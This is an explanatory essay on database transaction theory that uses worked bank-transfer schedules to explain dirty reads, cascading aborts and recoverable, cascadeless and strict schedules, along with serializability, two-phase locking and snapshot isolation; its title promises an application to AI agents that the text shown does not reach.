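# Cascading aborts and recoverable schedules, and what they imply for AI agents whose changes are used before they are approved

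## Transactions, commits and aborts

A cascading abort happens when a database system cancels one unit of work and must then cancel others because they used its results. A recoverable schedule is an order of events in which the system never declares work final while it depends on provisional work, so the system can always cancel cleanly. Both ideas come from the theory of transaction processing, which database researchers developed in the 1970s and 1980s so that many programs could share data even though some would fail. The same problem arises wherever people build on provisional work, and a recent case is AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a long task largely by itself. An agent may change a shared code base for hours, while colleagues and other agents use its changes before anyone has decided to keep them. How far the database theory helps with agents depends on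 what it assumes.

### A bank transfer

*Concurrency Control and Recovery in Database Systems* (Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman, 1987), the standard textbook, models a database as a set of named data items, each with a value. An item can be any size, such as one field of a record, a whole record or a disk page. Programs can read an item, which returns its value, or write it, which replaces the value. The system behaves as if it carried out these operations one at a time, so a read never returns a half-written value.

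The textbook's opening chapter, *The Problem*, describes a program that transfers money between two bank accounts. To move $100 between accounts that each hold $200, the program reads the first balance, writes $100 there, reads the second balance and writes $300 there. If the first balance is too small, it reports insufficient funds and stops without writing anything. Between the two writes, the recorded total is $100 short. Eswaran, Gray and colleagues (1976), in *The Notions of Consistency and Predicate Locks in a Database System*, used this gap to explain why a rule such as "the total stays the same" has to be checked after the whole group of writes rather than after each one. A transaction is such a group of reads and writes, which the system treats as one unit and which ends in exactly one commit or one abort.

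When a program starts a transaction, the system gives it an identifier, which the program attaches to every later read and write so that the system can track which transaction read what. For the same reason, the textbook's model allows transactions to affect each other only through the database. They must store any messages they exchange there as data items.

### Commit and abort

A commit is the system's guarantee to the user that it will not abort the transaction later and that the transaction's effects will survive a crash. *The Problem* uses a cash machine to show why this guarantee is needed. A customer making a deposit does not want to leave until the deposit is final, and the bank does not want to hand out cash until the withdrawal is final. Before the commit, the system can still abort the transaction, so the user should not rely on its output. This is true even if the transaction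 only reads data, because the values it read may later be undone.

Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, traced the idea of a transaction to contract law. The parties negotiate for as long as they like, and then a signature or a handshake binds them. After that, they can correct the result only through another transaction, as when an employer who has underpaid someone pays the difference. Bookkeepers had long followed the same rule, correcting a mistake with a new entry and leaving the old one in place.

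An abort undoes all of a transaction's changes. The transfer program may request one itself, as it does when funds are insufficient. If a crash occurs after the debit and before the credit, the program loses its place and cannot continue, so the system aborts the transaction when it recovers and puts the $200 back. The system may also abort a transaction if it discovers that it earlier gave that transaction a wrong value. Aborts are common. In *Principles of Transaction-Oriented Database Recovery*, Haerder and Reuter (1983) cited an estimate by Gray that 3 percent of transactions end abnormally, and they expected 10 to 100 such failures a minute.

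Their paper also introduced the acronym ACID for the four properties a transaction should have: atomicity (either all of it happens or none of it does), consistency (it leaves the data obeying the rules), isolation (other transactions do not see its unfinished work) and durability (its changes last once committed). Manuals for current systems still explain the idea this way. For example, the manual page *Transactions* for PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, illustrates all-or-nothing behaviour with a payment of $100 from Alice to Bob.

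When a transaction aborts, the system must restore each item the transaction wrote to the value it would have had if the transaction had never taken place, which may differ from the value it held just before the write. The system must also undo any other transactions that read what the aborted transaction wrote, and this causes cascading aborts.

### Writing a schedule down

The textbook's second chapter, *Serializability Theory*, uses a compact notation. `r1[x]` means that transaction T1 reads item x, and `w1[x]` that it writes x. `c1` is T1's commit and `a1` its abort. With x for the first account and y for the second, a successful transfer looks like this:

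`r1[x] w1[x] r1[y] w1[y] c1`

Now let a second transaction, T2, add up the two balances for a statement. A schedule is the order in which the system executes the operations of both. Here is one:

`r1[x] w1[x] r2[x] r1[y] w1[y] c1 r2[y] c2`

In this schedule, the transfer reads the first account and lowers it to $100. The statement reads the first account and gets $100. The transfer reads the second account, raises it to $300 and commits. The statement then reads the second account, gets $300 and commits. It prints the correct total of $400.

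However, `r2[x]` comes before `c1`, so for a while the statement held a figure that the system could still undo. Reading a value whose writer has not yet committed is called a dirty read. If the transfer had aborted just after this read, the statement would have shown $100 for an account that officially held $200 all along.

The notation deliberately leaves out the values and whatever the program computes between its reads and writes. The textbook models only the information available to the scheduler, the part of the system that decides the order of operations. The scheduler can detect that T2 read x and later wrote y, but not whether x affected y. The theory therefore assumes that every value a transaction writes may depend on everything it has read up to that point. It treats a program that reads x, ignores it and writes y the same as one that copies x into y.

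### Which transaction read from which

To know whom an abort affects, the system needs to know where each value came from. T2 reads x from T1 if three conditions hold:

1. T1 wrote x before T2 read it.
2. T1 had not aborted by the time of that read.
3. Every other transaction that wrote x in between had aborted before the read.

T2 reads an item from the last transaction that wrote it and had not aborted before the read. In `w1[x] r2[x]` this is T1. In `w1[x] w3[x] r2[x]` it is T3, whose write replaced T1's. If T3 aborts before the read, as in `w1[x] w3[x] a3 r2[x]`, its write is undone and T2 reads from T1. T2 "reads from T1" if it reads at least one item from T1.

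The definition applies whether or not T1 has committed. T2 reads x from T1 in both `w1[x] c1 r2[x]` and `w1[x] r2[x] c1`, but the read is dirty only in the second, where it happens before T1 commits.

Two cases look as if they should create a link and do not. One is the blind write, a write to an item that the transaction has not read:

`w1[x] w2[x] a1`

Suppose x starts at 1, T1 writes 2, T2 writes 3, and T1 then aborts. T2 did not read T1's value, so it can continue, and x should remain 3. Restoring the value x held before T1's write would set x to 1 and erase T2's write. Strict schedules prevent this by making T2 wait until T1 commits or aborts before overwriting x. In `w1[x] r2[x] w2[x] a1`, by contrast, T2 reads the 2 and adds one. The value of x is again 3 just before the abort, but T2 computed it from a value that the abort undoes, so T2 must abort too.

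The other case is a read that comes after the abort:

`w1[x] a1 r2[x]`

The system restores x to 1 before T2 reads it, so T2 gets 1. T2 has therefore read from whichever transaction wrote that earlier value, and T1's abort does not affect it. If the last two operations were swapped, giving `w1[x] r2[x] a1`, T2 would read 2, which the abort would then erase.

### Serializability

Transactions can also make each other's results wrong when none of them fails, and a separate requirement, serializability, deals with this. Suppose the transfer and the statement run again, but the statement reads the second account before the transfer updates it: `r1[x] w1[x] r2[x] r2[y] r1[y] w1[y] c1 c2`. The statement now adds $100 and $200 and prints $300, missing the $100 in transit. It would have included that $100 if the two had run one after the other, in either order. A schedule is serializable if its committed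 transactions have the same effect as they would have had running one at a time in some order. Two operations conflict if they touch the same item and at least one of them is a write. The usual form of serializability can be tested by drawing an arrow from one committed transaction to another whenever an operation of the first comes before a conflicting operation of the second. The schedule is serializable in this sense exactly when the arrows form no loop. In the faulty schedule, `w1[x]` comes before `r2[x]`, which gives an arrow from the transfer to the statement, and `r2[y]` comes before `w1[y]`, which gives an arrow back. In the earlier schedule, all arrows run from the transfer to the statement, so it is equivalent to doing the transfer first.

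Passing this test does not make a schedule safe against aborts. Take the earlier, correct schedule and let the statement commit first:

`r1[x] w1[x] r2[x] r1[y] w1[y] r2[y] c2 c1`

The arrows have not changed, and the schedule is still serializable. But between `c2` and `c1`, the system has committed a statement based on a transfer that it may still have to undo.

### Where the theory comes from

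According to Haerder and Reuter, the concept of a transaction began with work by Bjork and Davies on "spheres of control" in the early 1970s. They wanted data in use by one process to be marked to show how far others could rely on it, for example whether it might still change without notice. Eswaran and colleagues narrowed this idea to databases and called it a transaction.

Gray, Lorie and colleagues (1976) defined dirty data precisely in *Granularity of Locks and Degrees of Consistency* and graded transactions by how carefully they treat it. A degree 0 transaction does not overwrite the dirty data of other transactions. Each higher degree adds one requirement. At degree 1, the transaction commits none of its writes before it ends. At degree 2, it does not read dirty data. At degree 3, no other transaction changes what it has read until it completes.

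In the paper by Gray, Lorie and colleagues, a transaction commits an individual write when it gives up the right to undo that write. Their example is a process that logs readings from a gauge and commits each one as it arrives, so nobody can undo the process as a whole. A second program, which computes the mean and variance of the readings, has to commit both figures together so that an abort halfway does not leave one without the other. Later theory kept only this stricter pattern, in which each transaction commits once, at the end. Gray and his colleagues also saw a danger in committing early, because undoing such a transaction meant "cascading backup" to any others that had read its writes.

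Vassos Hadzilacos defined the classes of schedule that deal with this danger in papers between 1983 and 1988. His motive, given in the abstract of the last paper, *A theory of reliability in database systems* (1988), was that serializability is not an adequate standard of correctness once common failures occur. His 1987 textbook with Bernstein and Goodman set his definitions beside the serializability theorem of Gray and colleagues and fixed the vocabulary that the field still uses, except for its word for a schedule, "history".

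Schedules and histories also differ in what they include. The schedules of Gray, Lorie and colleagues omit any action that the system later undid. The textbook's histories keep the operations of aborted transactions, and the aborts themselves, so a reader can see which transactions had read a value before it was erased.

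## Why aborting one transaction forces others to abort

Suppose two items, x and y, both start at 1, and the system executes the operations below. The number after each comma is the value that the transaction writes.

`w1[x,2] r2[x] w2[y,3] a1`

*The Problem* introduces cascading aborts with an example in which x and y both start at 1. T1 changes x to 2, then T2 reads x and changes y to 3. When T1 aborts, the system undoes its write and restores x to 1. T2 has now read a value that x is treated as never having held, and it may have used that value to compute the 3. The system therefore aborts T2 as well and restores y to 1, which leaves both items as if neither transaction had run.

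T2 has to abort even though nothing went wrong in T2 itself, because an aborted transaction must leave no effects, and its effects include whatever other transactions computed from its writes. The system cannot detect whether a program used a value it read, so it has to treat every value read as if it had been used.

### Testing the premises

Without the first premise, aborting a transaction would only mean stopping it. A transfer that stopped after the debit would leave the accounts $100 short, and every other program using those accounts would need its own code to find and repair half-finished transfers. Compensation is a milder way to give up this premise. A new action offsets the old one instead of erasing it, which works only where a sensible offsetting action exists.

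Rejecting the second premise means undoing T1's writes without aborting the transactions that read them. In the example, x would return to 1 and y would stay at 3. Suppose T2's program sets y to one more than x. Without T1, T2 would have read 1 and written 2, so it could not have produced the 3. If T1 aborted because someone had typed the wrong amount, x would be restored, but y would still hold a value calculated from the wrong amount.

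Some systems still let a transaction read uncommitted values that the system later undoes, as degree 1 in *Granularity of locks and degrees of consistency* does. For this degree, Gray and his colleagues guaranteed only that undoing all the unfinished transactions would not erase the updates of completed ones. They guaranteed consistent data after undoing an unfinished transaction only if every transaction also avoided these dirty reads.

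Many current databases let users choose how strictly to separate transactions. The weakest standard setting, Read Uncommitted, allows a transaction to read changes that another has not yet committed. Jepsen's *G1a (Aborted Read)*, a reference page by an organisation that tests databases, describes a possible result, the aborted read, in which a committed transaction has read something that an aborted transaction wrote. The stricter setting Read Committed forbids this. Aborted reads also occur as bugs. They were among seven safety problems that Jepsen found when it analysed Redpanda, a message-queue system, together with its makers.

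The third premise follows from the scheduler's lack of information about what a program does with the values it reads. Aborting T2 whenever there is doubt is safer because an unnecessary abort does less harm than a missed one. If T2's program ignores x and always sets y to 3, an unnecessary abort only means that someone has to run the program again, and it will write 3 again. If the program sets y to x plus one and the system doesn't abort T2, the database keeps a wrong value that nobody has any reason to look for.

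A system can abort fewer transactions when it has more information about their operations. If T1 and T2 only add to a counter, for example, the system can subtract T1's addition and leave T2's in place. Plain reads and writes don't provide that information.

### When the reader has already committed

So far, T2 was still running when T1 aborted. Now let T2 commit first:

`w1[x,2] r2[x] w2[y,3] c2 a1`

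If T1 aborts after T2 has committed, the system can either leave T2 alone or abort it, and *The Problem* concludes, "Either way we are doomed." If the system leaves T2 alone, a committed result depends on a value that the abort undid, since `r2[x]` returned 2 when, without T1, it should have returned 1. If the system aborts T2, it breaks the guarantee that a commit is final, and T2's user may already have taken the money from the cash machine. Running T2 again with the right value does not help, because the new result would replace one that the system had declared final.

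The dilemma also assumes that a commit is final. *Trusted Recovery from Information Attacks* (Jajodia, Ammann and Liu, 2001) studies a situation in which committed transactions have to be undone. An attacker commits fraudulent transactions to a database, and legitimate transactions then read the false values and commit too. Restoring the whole database to its state before the attack removes the damage, but it also removes all the honest work done since, and more of that work is lost the longer the attack goes unnoticed. The paper instead proposes tracing which transactions depended on the malicious ones and repairing only the damaged part. This may be the best anyone can do after a break-in, but it would be unworkable as a normal way of running a database, because no customer could ever treat a deposit as final.

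The way out is to prevent the situation from arising. The system must not commit T2 while it might still have to abort T1. In the notation of *Serializability Theory*, a schedule is recoverable if it meets this condition for every pair of different transactions Ti and Tj:

If Ti reads from Tj and the schedule contains `ci`, then `cj` comes before `ci`.

The condition applies only between different transactions, because a transaction may read its own writes and cannot commit before itself. It also covers only reads of items in the database, so it does not cover a person who acts on a figure on a screen.

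After the dirty read `w1[x] r2[x]`, the two transactions can end in eight ways, depending on whether each commits or aborts and which ends first. *Transactional Information Systems* (Weikum and Vossen, 2002) goes through all eight and rejects three: `a1 c2`, `c2 a1` and `c2 c1`. In each of these, T2 commits without T1 having committed first. The other five are acceptable, including those in which T2 aborts for reasons unrelated to T1. T1 can then either commit or abort, because it never read anything from T2.

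The definition implies that if T1 aborts, T2 must abort too. A transaction ends only once, so after T1 aborts, `c1` can never appear. Since T2 read from T1, the rule then forbids `c2`, leaving abort as the only way for T2 to end. Recoverability therefore allows cascading aborts and sometimes causes them. It also allows dirty reads, as *Properties of Schedules* (2021), a set of lecture slides from the University of New South Wales, points out. It does guarantee that a cascade affects only transactions that have not yet committed.

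The system provides this guarantee by delaying commits. T2 can read x immediately and do all of its work, but if it finishes before T1, the system holds back `c2`. If T1 then commits, T2 may commit straight after it. If T1 aborts, T2 must abort too, which it still can because it has not committed. A third transaction that read from T2 has to wait for T2, so one slow transaction can delay the commits of all the transactions that depend on it, directly or indirectly, even if they have finished their work.

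### Finding the transactions to abort

When a transaction aborts, the system has to find everyone who depended on it, directly or through others. It can do so by following the "reads from" links outward:

1. Start a list with the aborted transaction on it.
2. Take a transaction from the list that has not had its turn, find every transaction that read from it, and add those that are not yet on the list.
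3. Repeat step 2 until every transaction on the list has had its turn.

The system then aborts every transaction on the list and undoes their writes. The search always ends because the number of transactions is finite and each can join the list only once.

Here is a schedule with five transactions, in which x, y and z all start at 1:

`w1[x,2] r2[x] w2[y,3] w4[x,7] r3[y] w3[z,4] r5[x] r5[z] a1`

| Transaction | Operations | Reads from | After T1 aborts |
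|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | writes x | none | has aborted |
| T2 | reads x, writes y | T1 | must abort |
| T3 | reads y, writes z | T2 | must abort |
| T4 | writes x without reading it | none | can continue |
| T5 | reads x and z | T4 and T3 | must abort |

The list of transactions to abort starts with T1. Only T2 read from T1, so T2 is added. T3 is added because it read y from T2, and T5 because it read z from T3. No transaction read from T5, so the search stops. The system changes y and z back to 1. It leaves x at 7 because T4 would have written 7 even if T1 had never run.

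T3 has to abort even though it shares no item with T1. T1 touched only x, and T3 touched only y and z. UNSW uses the same kind of chain to make this point. Someone investigating why T3 failed would have to know about T2 to understand it. The chain can be any length. *Releasing Locks As Early As You Can* (2021) describes the abort as reaching T2, then the transactions that read T2's dirty writes, "and so forth", with a corresponding waste of work.

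A single bad read is enough to force an abort. T5 read x from T4, which is fine, but it must abort because it read z from T3. This applies even to a transaction that only reads, like T5, as *Non-Monotonic Snapshot Isolation* (2013) states. There is nothing in the database to undo, so the abort means that the system does not confirm the answer and someone has to ask the question again.

If the schedule has been recoverable up to the abort, the search can never reach a committed transaction. A transaction in such a schedule commits only after every transaction it read from has committed. If the search reached a committed transaction, every earlier transaction in the chain would also have committed, including T1, which aborted. Delaying commits in this way is therefore enough to ensure that every cascade can be carried out.

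T4 can continue only because it wrote x without reading it. If its instruction had been "add 5 to x", a log might still show a single write, but the 7 would include T1's 2, and the correct value after the abort would be 6. Jepsen calls this a dirty update and notes that the usual definition of an aborted read doesn't cover it. One remedy is to treat every such write as a read followed by a write, which would put T4 on the list. Searches can also hide reads. A query that counts the accounts holding less than $150 returns no balances, but an uncommitted transfer can change the count.

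Weikum and Vossen describe a scheduler that would abort T4 even if its write were blind, because the scheduler follows links from a write to a later overwrite as well as to a later read. It follows overwrites because they model an abort as a series of further writes that reverse the original ones, and reversing T1's write to x after T4 has written there would interfere with T4's value. A system can avoid that extra abort if it can determine, as in the example, that x should stay at 7.

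Transactions can also read from one another in a ring. An exercise in Harvard's *Extra Practice* has three transactions arranged like this:

`w3[z] r2[z] w2[y] r1[y] w1[x] r3[x]`

Suppose T2 has read from T3, T1 from T2, and T3 from T1. Aborting any one of them forces the other two to abort, and the search for affected transactions stops when it returns to the first one. Even if nothing goes wrong, none of the three can commit, because each has to wait for another to commit first. The system therefore has to abort them all, which it would have to do anyway to keep the schedule serializable, since the conflicts form a cycle.

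To abort every dependent transaction, a system needs a record of which transactions read from which others. Undoing a write doesn't require this record, and Jajodia and colleagues observed in 2001 that the database systems of the time did not keep "reads from" information. A system that prevents transactions from reading uncommitted data has little need of it for ordinary aborts, but a system that allows these dirty reads has to record it. *High-Performance Concurrency Control Mechanisms for Main-Memory Databases* (2012) describes a design in which a transaction that uses uncommitted work registers with the transaction it depends on. If that transaction aborts, it sets an abort flag on each registered dependent.

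*Cooperative Update Exchange in the Youtopia System* (Kot and Koch, 2009) compares three ways of keeping the record, which differ in how exact they are. Youtopia was a research system in which many people maintained shared tables connected by rules. If someone added a tour of Niagara Falls to one table, a rule would add a blank review of that tour to another. Some of these follow-up changes had to wait for a person's decision, and other updates continued in the meantime. Aborts were particularly annoying in Youtopia because people might have to make the same decisions again.

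The crudest method kept no record and, when an update aborted, aborted every update with a later number. A second method, Coarse, assumed that an update depended on every earlier update that had written to a table the later one queried while checking the rules, even if the rows written did not matter. The third, Precise, checked whether the answer to the query would have been different without the earlier write. All three are safe because none of them misses a real dependency. Precise also shows how far a system can relax the third premise. It still cannot track what a program does with an answer, but a write that made no difference to the answer cannot have affected the program.

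Kot and Koch tested the methods on artificial data, with 100 tables, between 20 and 100 rules, and batches of 500 updates. They replaced each human decision with a random choice. Coarse and Precise both led to far fewer aborts than the crudest method, and with few rules Precise produced no cascading abort requests at all. Precise took longer per update because each check required additional queries. They suggested a compromise: using Precise for important updates, such as those that have already aborted several times, and Coarse for the rest. The total number of aborts still remained high because updates also conflicted with each other directly, and better records of what each update read don't prevent those conflicts.

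Even a perfect record only identifies which transactions must be aborted, and there may be a great many. *The Problem* describes this as a more serious drawback than the bookkeeping, because one abort can force uncontrollably many others.

### Why the rule must hold at every moment

One of the three endings that Weikum and Vossen reject looks harmless:

`w1[x,2] r2[x] c2 c1`

Both transactions commit, and the 2 that T2 read turns out to be valid. Someone who looked only at the finished schedule might see no reason to object. But the system has to choose an order without knowing how things will turn out, and a crash can come at any point. If it comes between `c2` and `c1`, the system has executed only this much:

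`w1[x,2] r2[x] c2`

When it restarts, the system keeps the transactions that had committed and undoes the rest. T1 had not committed, so x goes back to 1. T2 had committed, so the system keeps it, even though it read x as 2. A power failure after T2 commits but before T1 does can therefore cause the same dilemma, even if no transaction makes a mistake.

*Serializability Theory* turns this into a general requirement. A prefix of a schedule is the part up to some point, and its committed projection contains only the operations of transactions that had committed by then. After a crash at that point, the database should reflect the committed projection. A property of schedules is prefix commit-closed if, whenever a schedule has it, the committed projection of every prefix has it too. Any standard of correctness that is supposed to survive crashes must be prefix commit-closed. Otherwise a system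 could follow the standard, crash, and restart in a state that violates it.

In the example, the committed projection of the prefix is `r2[x] c2`. In that schedule, T2 would read the original value of x, which is 1, but it actually read 2. So after the crash, the database is supposed to reflect an execution that never happened.

In a recoverable schedule, a crash cannot leave a committed transaction that read from an unfinished one. Any transaction that committed before the crash did so after every transaction it read from, so their writes are also in the committed projection. The same is true of the transactions those read from, and so on. Deleting the unfinished transactions therefore does not change where any surviving read got its value. Each surviving transaction also still commits after those it read from, so recoverability is prefix commit-closed.

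A rule that inspected only the end result would fail this test, and the textbook has an example from serializability to show how easily that can happen. View serializability is a looser form of the property, which compares what each transaction read and which write to each item came last. Consider this schedule, in which all the writes are blind:

`w1[x] w2[x] w2[y] c2 w1[y] c1 w3[x] w3[y] c3`

At the end, x and y both hold T3's values, as they would if the transactions had run one after another. But just after `c1`, x holds T2's value and y holds T1's. If T1 and T2 had run one at a time, both items would hold values from whichever ran second. T3 later overwrites this mixture, but a crash just after `c1` would leave it in the database. *Serializability Theory* therefore defines view serializability to require that the committed projection of every prefix match a serial execution, and this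 schedule fails that test at `c1`.

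## Schedules that cannot cascade

In a recoverable schedule, the system can always complete a cascade of aborts, but nothing limits how many transactions the cascade reaches. A system can prevent cascades by never letting a transaction read a value that might still be undone. According to *The Problem*, database designers do this in practice. Many also stop transactions from overwriting such values.

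### Two stricter rules

*Serializability Theory* states both rules in the same form as recoverability. A schedule is cascadeless, or "avoids cascading aborts", if it meets this condition for every pair of different transactions Ti and Tj:

If Ti reads x from Tj, then `cj` comes before `ri[x]`.

In words, a transaction reads only values written by committed transactions or by itself. A schedule is strict if it meets a broader condition:

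If `wj[x]` comes before `ri[x]` or `wi[x]`, then `cj` or `aj` also comes before that operation.

In a strict schedule, once a transaction has written an item, no other transaction may read or overwrite it until the writer has committed or aborted. The cascadeless condition restricts only reads, so it allows one transaction to overwrite another's uncommitted value without reading it first.

To produce each kind of schedule, a system has to delay different operations:

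| Class | What the system delays | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | T2's commit | every transaction that T2 read from has committed |
| Cascadeless | T2's read of x | every earlier writer of x has committed or aborted |
| Strict | T2's read or write of x | every earlier writer of x has committed or aborted |

A system that delays reads doesn't also have to delay commits, because by the time T2 finishes reading, every transaction it read from has committed.

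### The same two transactions in four orders

The textbook separates the classes with one pair of transactions. T1 writes x, y and z. T2 reads u, writes x without reading it, then reads y and writes y. Suppose the system runs them like this:

`w1[x] w1[y] r2[u] w2[x] r2[y] w2[y] c2 w1[z] c1`

T2 reads y from T1 and commits while T1 still has z to write. If T1 failed at that point, the system would have to undo a value on which a committed transaction relied, so the schedule is not recoverable. Moving T2's commit to the end fixes this:

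`w1[x] w1[y] r2[u] w2[x] r2[y] w2[y] w1[z] c1 c2`

This schedule is recoverable but not cascadeless, because T2 still reads y before T1 commits. If T1 aborted instead of writing z, T2 would have to abort too. To avoid that, the system can make T2 wait for T1's commit before reading y:

`w1[x] w1[y] r2[u] w2[x] (T2 waits) w1[z] c1 r2[y] w2[y] c2`

Now the schedule is cascadeless. If T1 aborted instead of writing z, T2 would not yet have read anything from T1 and could carry on. However, T2 has already overwritten T1's uncommitted x, so the schedule is not strict. Delaying that write as well makes it strict:

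`w1[x] w1[y] r2[u] (T2 waits) w1[z] c1 w2[x] r2[y] w2[y] c2`

Here, the only thing T2 does before T1 commits is read u, an item T1 never touches. If T1 aborted before writing z, the system could ignore T2 when restoring x and y.

If nothing fails, all four schedules leave the database with the same values that running T1 and then T2 would. The delays matter only when T1 aborts or the system crashes.

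### Why strict schedules are cascadeless and recoverable

Every strict schedule is cascadeless, and every cascadeless schedule is recoverable. The textbook proves both from the definitions.

If Ti reads x from Tj in a strict schedule, then by the definition of "reads from", `wj[x]` comes before `ri[x]` and Tj has not aborted by the time of the read. Strictness requires Tj to have committed or aborted by then, so it must have committed. Therefore `cj` comes before `ri[x]`, as the cascadeless condition requires.

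Now take a cascadeless schedule in which Ti reads x from Tj and later commits. The cascadeless condition puts `cj` before `ri[x]`. A transaction's commit is always its last operation, so `ri[x]` comes before `ci`. Putting these together gives the order

`wj[x] < cj < ri[x] < ci`

where `<` means "comes before". Tj therefore commits before Ti, which is the condition for recoverability.

Neither statement holds in reverse. The schedule in which T2 overwrites x early but waits to read y is cascadeless but not strict, and the one that only delays T2's commit is recoverable but not cascadeless.

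### Serializability is a separate property

A serializable schedule may fail to be recoverable, cascadeless or strict. The schedule in which T2 commits too early is an example. It is serializable because T1's operation comes first in every conflict over x and y, so all the arrows run from T1 to T2. But it isn't recoverable, and by the proof above it therefore cannot be cascadeless or strict.

A schedule can also meet all three and still be wrong. *The Problem* has an example in which two customers pay into the same account, which holds $1,000. T1 deposits $100 and T2 deposits $100,000:

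`r1[x] r2[x] w2[x] c2 w1[x] c1`

Both transactions read a balance of $1,000. T2 writes $101,000 and commits. T1 then adds its $100 to the $1,000 it read earlier, writes $1,100 and commits. This erases T2's $100,000 deposit even though T2 had committed, an error called a lost update.

The schedule is strict, because the only operation that follows another transaction's write to x is `w1[x]`, and T2 had committed by then. But it is not serializable, because `r1[x]` comes before `w2[x]`, which gives an arrow from T1 to T2, and `w2[x]` comes before `w1[x]`, which gives one from T2 back to T1.

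T1's problem was a stale read. The $1,000 was a correct, committed balance when T1 read it, but T2 changed the balance before T1 used that value. Rules about uncommitted values can't prevent this, since no transaction read or overwrote one.

Weikum and Vossen describe a stronger class, rigorous schedules, that does prevent it. A rigorous schedule is strict, and no transaction in it may overwrite an item that another has read until the reader has ended. T2 would have to wait for T1 to finish before writing the new balance. Every rigorous schedule is serializable, because an arrow from one committed transaction to another means that the first committed before the second carried out the conflicting operation. The arrows therefore follow the order of the commits, and a loop would require some transaction to commit before itself.

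### Undoing a write by restoring the previous value

Although a cascadeless schedule already rules out cascades, there is reason to delay writes as well because of how systems undo them. Just before each write, a system can save the item's current value, called the before image. If the transaction aborts, the system puts that value back. *The Problem* notes that many databases implement aborts this way because it is so convenient.

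The method works only if the saved value is the right one to restore. The textbook's test is to delete all of the aborted transaction's operations from the schedule and see what value the item would then have.

Consider this schedule, in which x starts at 1:

`w1[x,2] w2[x,3] a1 a2`

The system saves 1 before T1's write and 2 before T2's write. The table shows the value x would have if the system restored those values, and the value x should have.

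| After | x if the system restores saved values | Correct value of x |
|---|---|---|
| `w1[x,2]` | 2 | 2 |
| `w2[x,3]` | 3 | 3 |
| `a1` | 1 | 3 |
| `a2` | 2 | 1 |

When T1 aborts, the system restores x to 1, which erases T2's write, as in the earlier example of a blind write. When T2 then aborts, the system restores x to 2, the value T1 wrote. Both transactions have aborted and should have left no effects, so x should be 1. The schedule is cascadeless because neither transaction has read anything, but the database ends up with a wrong value.

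When T1 aborts, the system might leave x alone because T2 has since overwritten it. That gives the correct value of 3 for the moment. But *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995) points out that the saved value is useless if T2 later aborts too, because the system would restore the 2 that T1 wrote.

*Concurrency Control for Transactions Part One* (Bernstein, 2012) observes that the method does work if the transactions abort in the opposite order. With `a2 a1`, x goes from 3 to 2 and then to 1. But when the system lets T2 overwrite x, it cannot predict which transaction will end first.

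Weikum and Vossen go through all eight ways the two transactions can end after `w1[x] w2[x]` and reject four: `a1 a2`, `a1 c2`, `c2 a1` and `c2 c1`. As with dirty reads, `c2 c1` goes wrong if the system crashes between the two commits, because restoring x to 1 would then erase T2's committed write.

A system could instead allow the overwrite and control the order in which the transactions commit or abort, as their scheduler that tracks overwrites does. It delays T2's commit until T1 has committed, and if T1 has to abort, it aborts T2 first. This is enough to undo transactions cleanly when the schedule is also serializable, but Weikum and Vossen consider strictness the most practical of the conditions they compare.

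In a strict schedule, T2 has to wait until T1 commits or aborts before writing x. If T1 aborts, the system restores x to 1 before T2 writes, so it saves 1 for T2. If T1 commits, the system saves 2, which is now a committed value. In both cases, the system will restore the right value if T2 aborts.

Berenson and colleagues give a second reason to prevent these overwrites, which applies even if nothing aborts. Suppose x and y must always be equal. T1 sets both to 1, and T2 sets both to 2:

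`w1[x,1] w2[x,2] w2[y,2] c2 w1[y,1] c1`

The result is x = 2 and y = 1, which neither transaction would have produced alone. A serializable system would prevent this even without a ban on overwriting uncommitted values, but many databases run at weaker settings and need the ban.

### Holding write locks until the end

The traditional way to produce strict schedules is with locks. A lock is a transaction's reservation on an item. A transaction takes a read lock before reading an item and a write lock before writing one. Several transactions can hold read locks on the same item at once, but while one holds a write lock, no other can hold any lock on that item.

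Locking each item only while using it does not guarantee serializability. In an example from Bernstein, T1 reads x and immediately releases its lock. T2 reads y, writes x and commits, and then T1 writes y:

`r1[x] r2[y] w2[x] c2 w1[y] c1`

The conflict over x gives an arrow from T1 to T2, and the conflict over y gives one from T2 to T1. Two-phase locking prevents such loops because it adds the rule that a transaction may not take another lock after releasing one. Under this rule, T1 would have to lock y before releasing x.

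This works because the arrows cannot form a cycle. An arrow from Ti to Tk means that Ti released a lock before Tk obtained a conflicting lock on the same item. If arrows led from Ti through other transactions and back to Ti, then Ti would have released a lock before obtaining another, which the rule forbids.

Two-phase locking alone does not guarantee recoverability. T1 can write x, release its lock once it needs no new ones, and keep running. T2 can then lock x, read it and commit before T1 does. Strict two-phase locking prevents this by making each transaction hold its write locks until it commits or aborts. No other transaction can read or overwrite x until then, so the schedule is both strict and serializable.

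Bernstein explains that the system can release read locks as soon as it receives the request to commit, but must keep write locks until it has processed the commit. Systems that lock this way usually keep a transaction's read locks until the end too, because they cannot determine whether the transaction will need more locks until the program requests a commit. According to Weikum and Vossen, holding every lock until the end produces exactly the rigorous schedules.

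With locks held this way, the two deposits can no longer overwrite each other. T1 and T2 both take a read lock on the balance. To write, each must wait for the other to release its read lock, so neither can continue. This is called a deadlock, and the system resolves it by aborting one of them. The other finishes its deposit, and the aborted one can run again with the new balance. No other transaction has to abort, because none has read anything from the aborted one.

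### Letting readers use the last committed value

A reader doesn't have to wait if the system keeps the old value of an item beside the new one. When T2 reads x while T1's write is uncommitted, a multiversion database returns the last committed version. T2 then reads from a transaction that has already committed, so the read is not dirty.

Berenson and colleagues illustrate the difference with a transfer of $40 between two accounts that hold $50 each. Suppose another transaction adds up the accounts after the transfer has debited the first and before it credits the second. If the database keeps one value per item and doesn't delay the read, the other transaction reads $10 and $50, a total of $60. A multiversion database avoids this dirty read by returning the older balances, $50 and $50. Each balance is out of date once the transfer commits, but the total of $100 is correct.

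A widely used form of this method is called snapshot isolation. Each transaction reads the data that had been committed when it started, together with its own changes. When it tries to commit, the system aborts it if another transaction has written to the same items and committed in the meantime. This "first committer wins" rule prevents the lost deposit, because T1 would have to abort and try again.

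Snapshot isolation does not guarantee serializability. The *Transaction Isolation* page of the PostgreSQL manual gives an example with a table in which class 1 contains the values 10 and 20, and class 2 contains 100 and 200. One transaction adds up class 1 and inserts the total, 30, into class 2. Another adds up class 2 and inserts 300 into class 1. If they had run one after the other, the second would have included the new row and got 330. Under snapshot isolation, neither reads the other's new row, and both can commit because they wrote different rows.

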